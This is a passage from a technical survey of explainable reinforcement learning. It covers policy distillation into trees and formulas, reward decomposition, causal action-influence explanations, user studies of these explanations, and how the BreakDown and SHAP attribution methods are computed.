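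Continuous actions are a separate problem because an ordinary tree can output only as many different values as it has leaves, so it jumps between them. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Physics-Aware Policy Distillation* (Al-Tamari and Kadour, 2026), a master's seminar project, distilled a pole-balancing network into a tree of depth 7. The tree kept the pole up for the full 1,000 steps in all 50 tests, as the network did, but its force switched rapidly back and forth while the network's was smooth. Such switching wears out real motors, and the return does not measure it. The project's figures for how far the pole swings contradict each other, so the project is weak evidence of stability.

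Putting a linear formula in each leaf removes most of these jumps. *ORCAID* (Lopez-Miguel, Eiter and colleagues, 2026) combines such formulas with oblique splits. Its algorithm splits the state space wherever one formula per action fits poorly, drops weights that make little difference, and merges neighbouring regions that a single formula can cover. For a pendulum, the result has three oblique splits and four regions with one short formula each. The ordinary tree used for comparison took more than 200 lines to print.

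On nine control tasks, ORCAID's policies earned between 78% and 103% of their teachers' returns. When landing a spacecraft with continuous thrust, ORCAID's policy earned 90% with a model size of 316 (roughly the number of weights and conditions a reader has to take in), while an ordinary tree earned 39% with a size of 4,099. Cubist, an older rule learner that also uses formulas but tests one feature at a time, earned 88% with a size of 1,161. ORCAID and Cubist earned similar returns on most tasks, so the formulas seem to account for most of the gain in return over an ordinary tree, and the slanted splits seem mainly to make the model smaller.

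Deproost and colleagues place reference points in the state space instead of splitting it, and give each point a linear formula. The agent uses the formula of the nearest point. The method adds points where the teacher's value estimates for the student's actions are lowest. For MountainCar with continuous force, one run needed only three formulas. Around the valley floor, the force is −1.846*x* + 39.945*v* − 1.567, where *x* is position and *v* is velocity. At *x* = −0.5, this gives −0.64 (to the left) for a car at rest and +0.55 (to the right) for a car rolling right at 0.03. Further up the right-hand slope, the formula is full force to the right.

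Using the value estimates to place the points kept the policies small. Random placement gave similar returns on three of the four tasks but needed about two to three times as many formulas. However, it is much harder to picture which point is nearest with 24 inputs than with two, and Deproost and colleagues acknowledge that the boundaries between regions may be too complex to give any insight.

### Pruning, charts and SHAP-based surrogates

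Another way to get a small tree is to grow a large one and cut it back. Ringer and Tokic count how often the agent visits each node and remove the least visited ones. A rarely visited node may handle an emergency, so after each batch of cuts they rerun the policy and accept the cuts only if the return stays above a threshold. When a batch fails, they split it in half and try each half, until they isolate the nodes that must stay. This safeguard works only for emergencies that occur in the test runs.

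Smaller trees did not always earn lower returns. On the continuous landing task, the average return was 237 with 1,024 leaves, 138 with 116 leaves, and 206 with 32 leaves, just above the usual pass mark of 200. Some of this variation may be noise, since the standard deviations across episodes were about 90 to 165. Still, the 32-leaf tree is far easier to read than the 1,024-leaf tree, and its average return is about an eighth lower.

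Bruninx and colleagues gave up branches altogether. They distilled a controller for an offshore wind farm into an explainable boosting machine, a model of the form

action = constant + Σ fᵢ(xᵢ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ)

Each fᵢ in the first sum is the effect of a single feature, drawn as a curve that a person can inspect on a chart. Each fᵢⱼ in the second sum is the interaction between two features, drawn as a heatmap. To explain one action, an operator reads a value off every chart and adds them up, and the total is exactly the action the controller takes.

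The farm can help balance the Belgian grid by cutting its output or otherwise deviating from its schedule, and every quarter of an hour it earns or pays money depending on whether it helped. In a simulation with real data from 2023, the neural teacher reduced these costs by 93% compared with no control, and the final readable model reduced them by 82%. A decision tree of depth 3 reduced them by 77%, and the simple price rule common in the industry by 54%.

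The experts' edits, not the chart format, caused most of the gap between the teacher and the final model. The first version, with five curves and ten heatmaps, cut costs by 89%. The researchers then removed effects that a market expert could not justify. For example, the model raised output when the farm had already delivered more than scheduled. That makes sense as a deliberate strategy, but the surplus may come from a forecasting error, in which case the model would add to it regardless of what the grid needs. The removals left one curve and six heatmaps and reduced the saving to 80%. Giving more weight to profitable decisions during distillation, an idea close to VIPER's, raised it to 82%.

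The charts also showed that the controller reduced output especially sharply when the price was between −150 and −200 euros per megawatt-hour, and less at even lower prices. The researchers investigated and found that the final price was more likely to end up negative in that range, possibly because competitors' automatic rules had not yet been triggered.

SILVER (2025) and *ReShap* both use SHAP values to build a readable surrogate policy. Researchers can run the surrogate in the environment and measure its return, which they can't do with SHAP values alone. If the attributions were misleading, the surrogate may perform badly and reveal the problem. But a surrogate can also earn a good return when the attributions described the original network incorrectly.

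### What readability costs in return

The table sets several students beside their teachers. MountainCar returns are negative because every step costs one point.

| Student | Task | Teacher's return | Student's return | Student's size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tree, Bastani and colleagues | Pong | 21 | 21 | 769 nodes |
| Tree, Bastani and colleagues | Half-cheetah | 4,189 | 4,014 | 9,757 nodes |
| Oblique tree, Engelhardt and colleagues | MountainCar | −101 | −107 | 1 split |
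| Tree, Ringer and Tokic | Half-cheetah | 8,898 | 5,023 | up to 1,024 leaves |
| Pruned tree, Ringer and Tokic | Lunar lander | 262 | 206 | 32 leaves |
| Nearest-point formulas, Deproost and colleagues | Lunar lander | 162 | 155 | 56 formulas |
| Nearest-point formulas, Deproost and colleagues | Bipedal walker | 313 | 226 | 117 formulas |

The share of the teacher's return that a student keeps depends heavily on how good the teacher was, so a claim that a readable policy "matches the neural network" means little without the network's own score. In half-cheetah, where a simulated two-legged robot has to run, Bastani and colleagues' tree kept 96% of its teacher's return. Ringer and Tokic's tree kept only 56% but earned more, because its teacher was more than twice as strong (the versions of the task may differ somewhat). On the lunar lander, Deproost and colleagues' student nearly matched its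 teacher, but the teacher averaged 162, below the pass mark of 200.

With that caution, the pattern is fairly clear. Readable policies lose little or no return on simple control tasks, and occasionally do better. On walking and running robots, they either lose a good deal of return or grow too large to read.

Kohler and colleagues ran the broadest comparison, distilling networks into about 40,000 small policies: linear formulas, trees, oblique trees and small neural networks. The class that best balanced return and readability varied by task, with a small neural network doing best on the lunar lander and a tree on Pong. They also found fairly readable policies that solved half-cheetah, but they counted a return of 3,000 as solving it, which is about a third of the return that Ringer and Tokic's teacher achieved.

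### Measuring readability without readers

Comparing a tree with a small network requires a measure of readability that works for both. Asking people to judge readability is expensive, and their answers depend on who they are and what they use the policy for. Many papers count nodes or parameters instead, but a single count cannot distinguish the effort of following one path through a tree from the effort of reading the whole tree.

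Kohler and colleagues measure the time a computer takes to choose one action, as a proxy for the effort of working out a decision by hand, and the size of the policy in bytes, as a proxy for the effort of reading all of it. Before measuring, they rewrite every policy as a plain list of Python instructions, without loops or fast array operations, much like the three-line MountainCar policy quoted earlier. Without this step, policies of the same class got nearly the same score whatever their size, because the measurements mostly reflected the software library.

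Trees were more readable than neural networks when readability was measured by computing time, which agrees with earlier user studies. But a network could be more readable than a tree with a similar number of parameters when readability was measured by size.

Both measures reflect only the amount of computation, not what it means. A tree that tests "gap to the next car" gets the same score as a tree of the same shape that tests the output of a hidden network unit. Ringer and Tokic, who count leaves, acknowledge a similar weakness: people may find a larger tree more readable if its attributes are clear.

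Lopez-Miguel and colleagues had six language models score ORCAID's policies and ordinary trees on 15 questions, such as how easy it would be to diagnose a failure. The scores clearly favoured ORCAID on seven of the nine tasks and were evenly split on the two hardest, Hopper (a one-legged robot) and half-cheetah. No people took part, and whether such scores agree with human judgement remains open. They may be less reliable for well-known tasks. *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* warns that a language model may explain a game-playing policy from what it already knows about the game, instead of describing the policy accurately.

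A more convincing test of readability is whether people can do something useful with the policy, such as repairing the simplified Pong tree. Lopez-Miguel and colleagues give another example, based on the left-right symmetry of many control tasks. They mirrored rules that ORCAID had extracted from a network and forced the network to obey the mirrored rules in the corresponding states. If the return rose, the network had been handling one side worse than the other. For a double pendulum, 38% of the attempts improved on the original network, by up to 5%.

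### Where readability is lost

The number of inputs matters most for readability. Kohler and colleagues used properties of the tasks to predict how readable a good policy would be. The number of state features accounted for 81% of the predictive importance for computing time and 36% for size. None of their policies solved Seaquest, an Atari game with 180 inputs, although their search may have missed a readable policy that does. Oblique splits help little here, because each one can have a weight for every feature, so a single split over 180 inputs could contain up to 181 numbers.

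Images are worse, because a single pixel means little. The readable Atari policies take as input a list of objects or a few measurements, which another program has to extract from the screen. The Pong tree does not use pixels, and the *ReShap* tree described earlier tests the outputs of a neural network. In both cases, the readable part of the agent begins after another part has recognised what is on the screen, and the tree will not show errors made in that step.

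Readable policies become much larger when actions have many dimensions. Half-cheetah has 17 inputs and six motors. A full linear formula for each motor has 17 weights and a constant, so one region of the state space takes 6 × 18 = 108 numbers. If the policy uses fixed forces instead of formulas, even three settings per motor give 729 combinations, and a tree needs a separate leaf for each one it uses. ORCAID's half-cheetah policy has a size of 3,215 even after simplification, and it achieves only 78% of the teacher's return.

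Even in a large tree, a single decision can be easy to trace. If the 9,757-node half-cheetah tree were perfectly balanced, an engineer could trace any one action in about 13 tests, but reading the whole policy would mean going through nearly 4,900 leaves. Better features can shrink a tree without changing its form. Al-Tamari and Kadour gave their tree an extra input they call pole urgency, which is the pole's angle plus a multiple of its rotation speed. A test on this one number draws the same kind of slanted boundary as an oblique split, and an engineer can say what it means. Inventing such a feature requires knowing the physics well, which is feasible for a pole on a cart but much harder for a running robot.

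## Agents that learn an explanation together with the policy

Readable trees and programs work best on tasks with few inputs and few motors. For harder tasks, some researchers keep the neural network but have the agent learn something a person can interpret while it learns to act. Reward decomposition splits the value estimate by type of reward. With an action influence model, the agent learns equations for how actions change the world. Heuillet and colleagues classify these models as transparent too, although the agent does not use the equations to choose its actions.

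### One value estimate per type of reward

Many reward functions add up several terms. A simulated lunar lander, for example, loses points for burning fuel or crashing and gains points for landing safely. Ordinary training uses only the total, so the value estimates don't show which term made an action look good. *Explaining Deep Adaptive Programs via Reward Decomposition* (Erwig, Fern and colleagues, 2018) used named reward types to explain learned decisions. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Reward Decomposition* (Juozapaitis, Koul and colleagues, 2019) showed how to train agents with decomposed rewards correctly and how to shorten the explanations.

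The designer writes the reward as a sum over types *c*, and the agent learns one Q-function for each type:

R(s,a) = Σ R_c(s,a)

Q(s,a) = Σ Q_c(s,a)

Q_c(s,a) is defined like Q(s,a) but counts only rewards of type *c*. The second equation holds if every Q_c refers to the same policy, because the expected value of a sum is the sum of the expected values.

Splitting the value estimate does not necessarily make the agent perform worse. *Value Function Decomposition for Iterative Design of Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2022) reports that a decomposed agent, trained with an additional method, CAGrad, matched or beat the ordinary version in every environment tested.

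### Comparing two actions

A reward difference explanation shows, type by type, how much better or worse one action is than another:

Δ_c = Q_c(s,a₁) − Q_c(s,a₂)

Suppose the lander fires its main engine instead of doing nothing, and its estimates are as follows.

| Reward type | Fire engine | Do nothing | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crash avoidance | −1 | −6 | +5 |
| Fuel | −3 | −1 | −2 |
| Position | 4 | 3 | +1 |
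| Total | 0 | −4 | +4 |

The agent fires the engine because it predicts that the lower risk of a crash and the better position are worth more than the fuel.

Three differences are easy to read, but one agent that plays the video game Dota 2 has more than ten types of reward. Juozapaitis and colleagues therefore define a minimal sufficient explanation, which is the smallest set of advantages whose sum exceeds the sum of the disadvantages. A program can find it by adding advantages from the largest down until they exceed that total. In the example with three differences, the only disadvantage is 2 points of fuel, so crash avoidance (+5) is sufficient and the explanation leaves out position.

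A second set shows why every advantage in the first set is necessary. Suppose the differences were crash avoidance +5, position +3, fuel −6 and tilt −1. The disadvantages add up to 7, so the explanation needs both advantages. Without position, the advantages would total 5, which fuel alone outweighs, so the second set contains fuel and leaves out tilt. If an action is better on every type, both sets are empty.

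The result depends on how the designer divides the reward. If the designer split crash avoidance in the first example into five types worth +1 each, the smallest sufficient set would contain three reasons instead of one, even though the lander would behave exactly the same way.

### How training can make the components misleading

The chart always shows the agent's comparison correctly, but whether each component correctly predicts future reward depends on how the agent learned it. After each step, training moves Q_c(s,a) towards

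r_c + γQ_c(s′,a′)

where r_c is the reward of type *c* just received, s′ is the next state and a′ is an action there. Juozapaitis and colleagues compare three ways of choosing a′.

The paper's own method, drQ, uses the action with the highest total, which is the one the trained agent would take. The paper proves that each component converges to the correct value for the best policy when the agent stores its values in a table, but the proof does not cover neural networks.

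An earlier method, HRA (hybrid reward architecture), uses the action that is best for type *c* alone. Each component therefore predicts rewards as if the agent will pursue only that type from now on, and the sum can count rewards that the agent cannot collect together. In a small grid world, an HRA agent stood directly below a treasure worth 15 points. Going up would have earned the treasure and ended the episode, but the agent kept walking into a wall and collected nothing. For a step into the wall, the treasure component still predicted nearly 15, because the agent could go up next, and the gold component predicted extra points from gold bars elsewhere, so the sum was higher than 15.

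The third method, drSARSA, uses the action the agent actually takes next during training, including random exploratory actions. Its components therefore reflect reward lost through mistakes that the agent no longer makes once exploration is switched off.

The grid world was small enough for the researchers to calculate the true values. The components learned by drQ and drSARSA matched them almost exactly, while HRA's were far off. The lunar lander was too complex for this check, but the components still revealed faults. HRA predicted large positive values for some reward types that can only be penalties, such as the one for high speed. The researchers traced this to the optimiser, the procedure that adjusts the network's parameters. In the agents that landed well, most decisions depended on shaping rewards, extra points that guide learning, such as those for approaching the pad. The crash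 penalty had hardly any influence, even near the ground. An engineer who saw only the total values would probably have missed both problems.

The components are still neural networks, so training them correctly does not make them readable. *Value Function Decomposition for Iterative Design of Reinforcement Learning Agents* points out that they also apply only to the policy the agent has learned. If a designer doubles the fuel penalty and retrains the lander, the new policy may burn much less fuel, so the designer cannot work out its values by doubling the old fuel component.

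### Predicting more than reward types

A component shows how much reward of one type the agent expects, but not when. *Explaining an Agent's Future Beliefs through Temporally Decomposing Future Reward Estimators* (2024) splits the expected reward by future time step instead of by type. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Temporal Policy Decomposition* (2025) splits it by both, so a user could see that the lander expects to spend fuel over the next few steps and gain the landing bonus much later.

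*TalkToAgent* (2025) automates the designer's part of the work. A language model reads the reward function's code, identifies meaningful components and rewrites the code to return them separately. An engineer can check the arithmetic by running both versions on the same steps and comparing the totals. That check would not reveal a misleading label, such as "safety" for a term that mostly rewards speed.

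In *Contrastive Explanations for Reinforcement Learning via Embedded Self Predictions* (2020), Lin, Lam and Fern let the agent predict properties of the future, such as energy use or time spent in a region. A second network combines these predictions into Q(s,a), so the properties need not add up to the reward. To compare two actions, their method moves in a straight line from one action's predictions to the other's and averages the second network's sensitivity to each prediction along the way. Multiplying each average by the change in that prediction gives the prediction's contribution, and the contributions add up to the difference in Q(s,a). However, nobody can interpret the second network, and a single contribution may combine effects that depend on several predictions jointly.

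### What people learn from reward charts

In *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* (2019), Anderson, Dodge and colleagues had 124 people without AI training watch an agent play a simple strategy game. At each of 14 decisions, participants predicted which object the agent would attack. They then saw what it did, with reward bars, saliency maps, both or neither. At the end, they described how the agent made decisions.

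People who saw both reward bars and saliency maps described the agent significantly better than people who saw neither (p = 0.005). When the researchers pooled the groups, people who had seen reward bars did better than those who had not (p = 0.012), while the evidence that saliency maps helped was weaker (p = 0.086). The results for predictions were mixed. At three of the 14 decisions, people who saw both explanations were the least accurate, apparently because the extra information overwhelmed them, and people who saw neither were the most accurate.

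The bars also showed the flaw in SARSA training. They showed large predicted penalties for damaging friendly forts, even for attacks on enemies, because the agent had sometimes attacked friends at random while exploring. Eight participants, all of whom had seen the bars, noticed this "paranoia". The bars helped them find a fault in the estimates, but would have misled anyone who read them as a forecast of the trained agent's behaviour.

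In *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Septon, Huber and colleagues (2022) asked 127 people about driving agents and 159 about Pacman agents. Participants had to say which of two reward types, such as speed or staying in the right-hand lane, an agent prioritised. Reward bars significantly improved their answers in both studies but had little effect on their confidence or satisfaction.

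These results are good evidence that people can read the bars, but weaker evidence that the bars are accurate. The agents used HRA, whose components can be far from their true values. In Pacman, the researchers also worked out the correct answers partly from the agents' Q-values, which the bars display. They acknowledge that the task may have suited reward decomposition too well.

Bars may work better when people can also see what the agent's choice leads to. In *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents Through Counterfactual Action Outcomes*, Amitai, Septon and Amir (2023) made short videos showing a driving agent's next few steps alongside what would have happened if it had first taken its second-best action. The table gives the share of questions about the agents' priorities that people answered correctly.

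| Explanation | Study 1 (115 people) | Study 2 (49 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Summary videos only | 0.31 | not tested |
| Outcome videos | 0.42 | 0.40 |
| Reward bars | 0.45 | 0.48 |
| Reward bars and outcome videos | 0.64 | 0.63 |

The combination was significantly better than either explanation alone in both studies. Yet 26 of the 49 people in the second study ranked the combination last, so users' preferences are a poor guide to which explanation informs them best.

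However, comparisons don't always help. In *(When) Are Contrastive Explanations of Reinforcement Learning Helpful?* (2022), Narayanan, Lage and Doshi-Velez tested explanations that describe a whole policy by how it differs from a familiar one. Complete descriptions generally worked better when they were as short as the comparison or shorter, and no worse when they were longer. The study didn't directly test charts that compare two actions, but it is a reason not to assume that a comparison is easier to understand.

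### Action influence models

*Explainable Reinforcement Learning Through a Causal Lens* (Madumal, Miller and colleagues, 2019) presents a method that explains an agent's action by the chain of effects linking it to a reward. The main example is an agent that plays a simplified version of StarCraft II, a strategy game in which players construct buildings, train units and attack an opponent. The method has three stages.

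1. A person draws a graph of causes and effects. According to *Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2020), the StarCraft graph has nine variables, including the numbers of supply depots, barracks, friendly units and destroyed enemy buildings. Each arrow carries the name of an action. For example, arrows run from supply depots and barracks to friendly units, because training a unit depends on both.
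2. While the agent trains, a program fits an equation to each variable and each action that affects it, using the agent's recorded experience. One equation predicts the number of friendly units after the agent trains a unit, given the numbers of depots and barracks.
3. To answer a question, the program follows the arrows from the action to the variables that bring reward.

If a user asks "Why build a supply depot?", the path runs from supply depots to friendly units to destroyed enemy units and buildings. On longer paths, the program keeps only the first and last links, so the answer gives the immediate effect and the goal.

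To answer "Why not build barracks?", the program uses the equations to estimate the conditions under which barracks would be the better choice, then compares them with the actual state. In Madumal and colleagues' example, the agent has one supply depot, while the conditions for barracks include having three. The program therefore answers that building a depot is more desirable because it provides more depots, which serve the goal of destroying enemy units and buildings.

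The agent's network never uses this graph. If a quirk of training made the agent build depots too often, the program's explanation would still be that depots help destroy the enemy, because the path in the graph leads there. The explanation gives a good reason for the action, but that may not be why the agent chose it.

Madumal and colleagues tested whether the equations could predict the agent's next action. Linear equations predicted it correctly 95% of the time in StarCraft, 68% on the lunar lander and 57% on a two-legged walking robot, whose continuous actions the method cannot handle accurately. The StarCraft explanations therefore at least fit the agent's behaviour, but those for the walking robot are much less reliable.

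The graph may also be wrong. If the designer leaves out an effect, it can never appear in an answer. A wrong arrow may still get a convincing equation, because two quantities can rise together without one causing the other. Madumal and colleagues name the need for a ready-made graph as a weakness. Saulières describes later work by Yu and colleagues that learns the graph from the agent's interactions and handles continuous actions. This avoids the designer's mistakes, but the learned graph can also be wrong.

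### Causal explanations improve predictions but not trust

Madumal and colleagues tested their explanations on 120 people, divided evenly into four groups. Participants watched clips of the StarCraft agent and could ask "why" and "why not" questions. They then predicted the agent's next action in eight new clips, scoring two points for a correct answer, one for "I don't know" and none for a wrong answer.

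| Explanation | Mean score out of 16 |
|---|---|
| Causal | 10.90 |
| Causal, with more detailed actions | 10.20 |
| Relevant variables only | 8.97 |
| None | 8.53 |

The standard causal explanations were significantly better than no explanation (p = 0.006) and than a list of relevant variables (p = 0.034). The detailed version was not significantly better than either. Always answering "I don't know" would have scored 8, so people without explanations had learned almost nothing useful from the clips. Even the best group scored far below the maximum.

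Participants also rated the causal explanations higher than the list of variables on completeness, sufficient detail and satisfaction. But the explanations did not significantly increase any of the four measures of trust, which were confidence in the agent and its perceived predictability, reliability and safety. Madumal and colleagues suggest that people may need more interaction with the agent, or that the agent may not be a trustworthy player. If it isn't, an explanation that raised trust would have done harm.

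### Sub-goals and prototypes

In a hierarchical agent, the sub-goals serve as the explanation. For the cube-moving robot arm mentioned earlier, Heuillet and colleagues present the high-level part's value estimates as a heat map of the table, which shows where the arm will try to move the cube next and which other places the agent rated highly. In another design, when the agent fails at its task, a network describes in words what the agent did achieve, such as picking up the purple ball instead of the red one, and the agent learns from the new description.

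Saulières counts 20 works that use hierarchical policies, of which 12 aim at interpretability. The plan may be readable, but the low-level part that carries it out is often a neural network. The label on a step can also describe more than the agent has learned to do. Suppose a household robot gets its reward for "go to the kitchen" as soon as it reaches the kitchen door. It may learn to stop in the doorway, although a user who reads the plan will expect it to go in. Heuillet and colleagues caution that the modules an agent develops may not correspond to the concepts a person would use to divide up the task.

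A prototype-based policy explains a decision by pointing to similar cases. A driving agent might compare the current scene with a few stored examples, find that it most resembles "car ahead braking sharply", and brake. A person can then judge whether the comparison makes sense. The nearest-point policies of Deproost and colleagues work similarly, but use reference points instead of example scenes and measure distance directly on the state features. When the input is an image, a neural network usually has to compute the similarity. It may match two scenes because of their lighting instead of the braking car, and the user would see which example was matched but not why.

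## How BreakDown, SHAP and LIME compute an attribution

The methods in the previous section require designers to build an explanation into the agent or to draw a causal graph for it. In their basic forms, BreakDown, SHAP and LIME only need to run a trained policy on chosen states and record its outputs. Each tool then gives every feature a number, but these numbers measure different quantities and can differ even for a policy with two features.

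### The braking example

Suppose a driving policy outputs 1 (brake) when an obstacle is near and the car is fast, and 0 otherwise. An engineer wants to explain why it braked in a state where both conditions held. The background data contain four combinations in equal numbers: near and fast, near and slow, far and fast, and far and slow.

BreakDown and SHAP both start from the average output when only some features are known. To calculate it, a program keeps the known features at their values in the explained state, fills in the others from each background state in turn, runs the policy and averages the results. v(S) denotes this average when S is the set of known features.

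- Neither feature known: v = 0.25, because one combination in four leads to braking.
- Only "near" known: v = 0.5, because the car is fast in half the background states.
- Only "fast" known: v = 0.5, for the same reason.
- Both known: v = 1, the policy's actual output.

The two tools divide up the difference between the last number and the first, which is 0.75.

v(S) can be defined in more than one way. When Lundberg and Lee (2017) introduced SHAP in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, they used an average over states that are likely given the known features. Because that average is hard to estimate, they suggested approximating it by drawing the missing features without regard to the known ones. The two definitions agree in this example because knowing that an obstacle is near gives no information about the speed. They usually differ on real driving data, where cars slow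 down near obstacles.

### BreakDown follows one order

Staniak and Biecek (2018), in *Explanations of model predictions with live and breakDown packages*, presented BreakDown as a way to split a prediction into parts that belong to particular features. The program fixes the features one at a time and records how much the average output changes at each step. The contribution of feature *i*, once the features in S are fixed, is

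v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)

If the program fixes "near" first, the average rises from 0.25 to 0.5 and then to 1. "Near" gets 0.25 and "fast" gets 0.50. In the reverse order, "fast" gets 0.25 and "near" gets 0.50. The contributions add up to 0.75 either way. The feature fixed second gets more because its effect depends on the first, and BreakDown assigns all of that joint effect to the second.

The order therefore matters, and Staniak and Biecek choose it greedily. One version starts with nothing fixed and repeatedly fixes the feature that moves the average furthest from its starting point. The other starts with everything fixed and repeatedly releases the feature whose release changes the output least. In the braking example the two features tie, so which one gets 0.50 depends on how the software happens to break ties.

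Without a tie, the feature with the larger effect on its own can receive the smaller contribution. Suppose obstacles are near in 40% of the background states and, independently, speed is high in 50%. The average output is then 0.2. Fixing "near" raises it to 0.5, while fixing "fast" raises it to 0.4, so the greedy rule puts "near" first. "Near" therefore contributes 0.3, and "fast" contributes the remaining 0.5.

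BreakDown needs little computation. With 27 features, the greedy search that starts with nothing fixed computes 27 averages at the first step, 26 at the second and so on, or 378 in total. A later version, documented by the R Project, sets the order before calculating the contributions, which takes about two averages per feature, or about 54 here. This version can also check pairs of features. Gosiewska and Biecek (2020), in *Do Not Trust Additive Explanations*, subtract the two separate effects from the joint effect, which in the braking example gives 0.75 − 0.25 − 0.25 = 0.25. The program can then show "near and fast" as a single item worth 0.75.

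### SHAP averages over every order

SHAP removes the dependence on order by averaging. It uses the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a group's earnings among its members. With *n* features, the value for feature *i* is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every set S that does not contain *i*, and |S| is the number of features in S. The second bracket is a BreakDown contribution. The first bracket is the share of all orders in which the features in S come before *i* and the rest come after it. There are |S|! ways to arrange the earlier features, (n − |S| − 1)! ways to arrange the later ones, and n! orders. Gosiewska and Biecek use this count to prove that the Shapley value is the average of the BreakDown contributions over all orders.

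With two features, each order has a weight of one half. "Near" gets ½ × 0.25 + ½ × 0.50 = 0.375, and "fast" gets the same.

The case for this rule rests on a set of axioms, which game theorists usually state as follows:

- Efficiency: the contributions add up to the difference between the output and the average.
- Symmetry: two features that change v equally, whatever else is known, get equal contributions.
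- Dummy: a feature that never changes v gets zero.
- Additivity: if an output is the sum of two others, each feature's contribution is the sum of its contributions to those two.

Only the Shapley value satisfies all four. Efficiency and symmetry alone determine the attributions in the braking example, because the two features are interchangeable and so each gets half of the 0.75. BreakDown satisfies efficiency but not symmetry.

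Lundberg and Lee derive the same formula from a different set of properties. They call efficiency "local accuracy", and their most distinctive property is consistency. Consistency requires that a feature's attribution not fall when the model changes so that the feature's effect grows or stays the same, whichever other features are known.

Lundberg, Erion and Lee (2018), in *Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles*, show that a method that uses a single order can fail this test. Their first decision tree predicts a disease risk of 80 for patients with both fever and cough and 0 for everyone else, so it has the same form as the braking policy. The average risk is 20. Saabas's earlier method follows the tree from top to bottom and credits each change in the average to the feature tested there. This tree tests fever before cough, so for a patient with both symptoms, fever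 gets 20 and cough gets 40. The second tree adds 10 points of risk for any patient with a cough, and it tests cough first. Cough then gets 25 and fever gets 40, although cough matters more than before. SHAP raises cough from 30 to 35 and leaves fever at 30.

The same researchers described the first tree to 34 people and asked them to divide the 60-point rise in risk between fever and cough. The most common answer was an equal split. This suggests that SHAP matches many people's sense of fair credit in a very simple case. The study did not test whether SHAP's numbers help anyone predict what a model will do.

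The axioms single out one set of contributions only after someone has chosen v. In *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) say this is often the most consequential choice in a Shapley-based attribution, because different definitions of a missing feature give different Shapley values whenever features depend on one another. Two engineers who use different definitions can therefore both compute SHAP values correctly for the same decision and get different results.

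### The cost of exact SHAP values

The formula uses v(S) for every set of features, and *n* features have 2ⁿ sets. An agent with eight features has 256 sets, which is manageable. Ant, a simulated four-legged robot, has 27 features, so it has about 134 million sets. With 100 background states, explaining one decision exactly would take more than 13 billion runs of the policy. Chen, Covert and colleagues note in *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022) that exact computation is NP-hard in general, so nobody expects a fast exact method that works for every model.

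The simplest approximation is to average BreakDown over a random sample of orders. The R package described in ModelOriented's *Model Agnostic Instance Level Variable Attributions* uses 25 orders by default, and a worked example in *Explaining Models and Predictions*, a chapter of *Tidy Modeling with R*, uses 20. In the braking example, each random order gives "near" either 0.25 or 0.50, and an average over 25 orders would typically differ from 0.375 by about 0.025. Sampling also lets the software show how much a feature's contribution varies between orders. From a spread of 0.25 to 0.50, the engineer can see that 0.375 averages two quite different values.

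KernelSHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced, estimates all the contributions together by fitting a linear model. Each set of known features becomes a row of ones (known) and zeros (unknown), and the target for that row is v(S). The program fits

g(z) = φ₀ + φ₁z₁ + … + φₙzₙ

by weighted least squares, where a row with *k* known features has the weight

(n − 1) / [ C(n,k) × k × (n − k) ]

and C(n,k) is the number of sets of that size. The weight is largest when almost everything or almost nothing is known. With ten features, a row with one known feature counts 70 times as much as a row with five. When all features are known, or none, the formula divides by zero and the weight is infinite. In practice this means that the fitted model has to match the actual output and the average output exactly.

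In the braking example, two of the four rows have infinite weight, which forces φ₀ to be 0.25 and the two contributions to add up to 0.75. The other two rows have equal weights and equal targets of 0.5, so the best fit splits the 0.75 equally and again gives 0.375 each. When only one feature is known, the fitted model predicts 0.25 + 0.375 = 0.625, while the true average is 0.5. A linear model cannot match all four rows of this policy, and KernelSHAP's weights leave the error in the two rows where only one feature is known.

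With many features, KernelSHAP fits its model to a sample of the rows, so repeated runs give slightly different answers. Lundberg and Lee tested it on decision trees with 10 and 100 input features and found that it needed fewer runs of the explained model than sampling orders did to reach similar accuracy. It can still be slow. In *Exploring the Reliability of SHAP Values in Reinforcement Learning*, Engelhardt, Lange and colleagues applied it to agents that control simulated robots, and explaining 1,000 states took hours for the larger robots. At that speed, an engineer could use it to study a recorded failure but not to get explanations while the robot was moving.

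### Faster versions for linear models, trees and networks

The specialised versions of SHAP save time by using the structure of the model. LinearSHAP is the simplest. In a linear model, a feature adds the same amount in every order, so no averaging over orders is necessary. If missing features come from the background data without regard to the known ones, the contribution of feature *i* is

wᵢ × (xᵢ − average of xᵢ)

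where wᵢ is the feature's weight. BreakDown gives the same result for linear models. Staniak and Biecek subtract the average because wᵢxᵢ alone would change if someone moved the zero point of a scale, for example by switching from Celsius to Fahrenheit.

In the three-score MountainCar policy quoted earlier, the score for pushing left is 0.969*x* − 30.830*v* + 0.575, where *x* is position and *v* is velocity. Suppose the background averages are *x* = −0.4 and *v* = 0. For a car at *x* = −0.5 rolling left at *v* = −0.03, position contributes −0.10 and velocity contributes +0.92. These values are exact, but they explain only the score for pushing left. The policy chooses an action by comparing all three scores, and that comparison is not linear. To explain why pushing left scored higher than pushing right, an engineer could apply the same attribution formula to the difference between those two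 scores.

TreeSHAP explains decision trees and sums of trees. A direct calculation would send every set of known features through the tree separately. When the tree tests an unknown feature, the calculation follows both branches and weights each one by the share of training examples that took it. TreeSHAP instead goes through the tree once and tracks what proportion of the sets of each size would reach each leaf. It tracks each size separately because the Shapley weights depend on set size. For T trees with at most L leaves each, a depth of D and M features, this reduces the number of operations from the order of T × L × 2ᴹ to the order of T × L × D². Lundberg and colleagues report that a model with 1,000 trees of depth 10 and 100 features took 0.08 seconds to explain. A second version fills in unknown features from background data instead of weighting branches by the training examples that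 took them.

TreeSHAP is therefore a natural choice for an agent whose policy is a large distilled tree.

DeepSHAP is the version of SHAP for neural networks. It builds on DeepLIFT, which compares the explained input with a reference input and passes the change in output back through the network layer by layer. At each unit, DeepLIFT's "rescale" rule divides the change in the unit's output by the change in its input and uses this ratio to distribute the credit.

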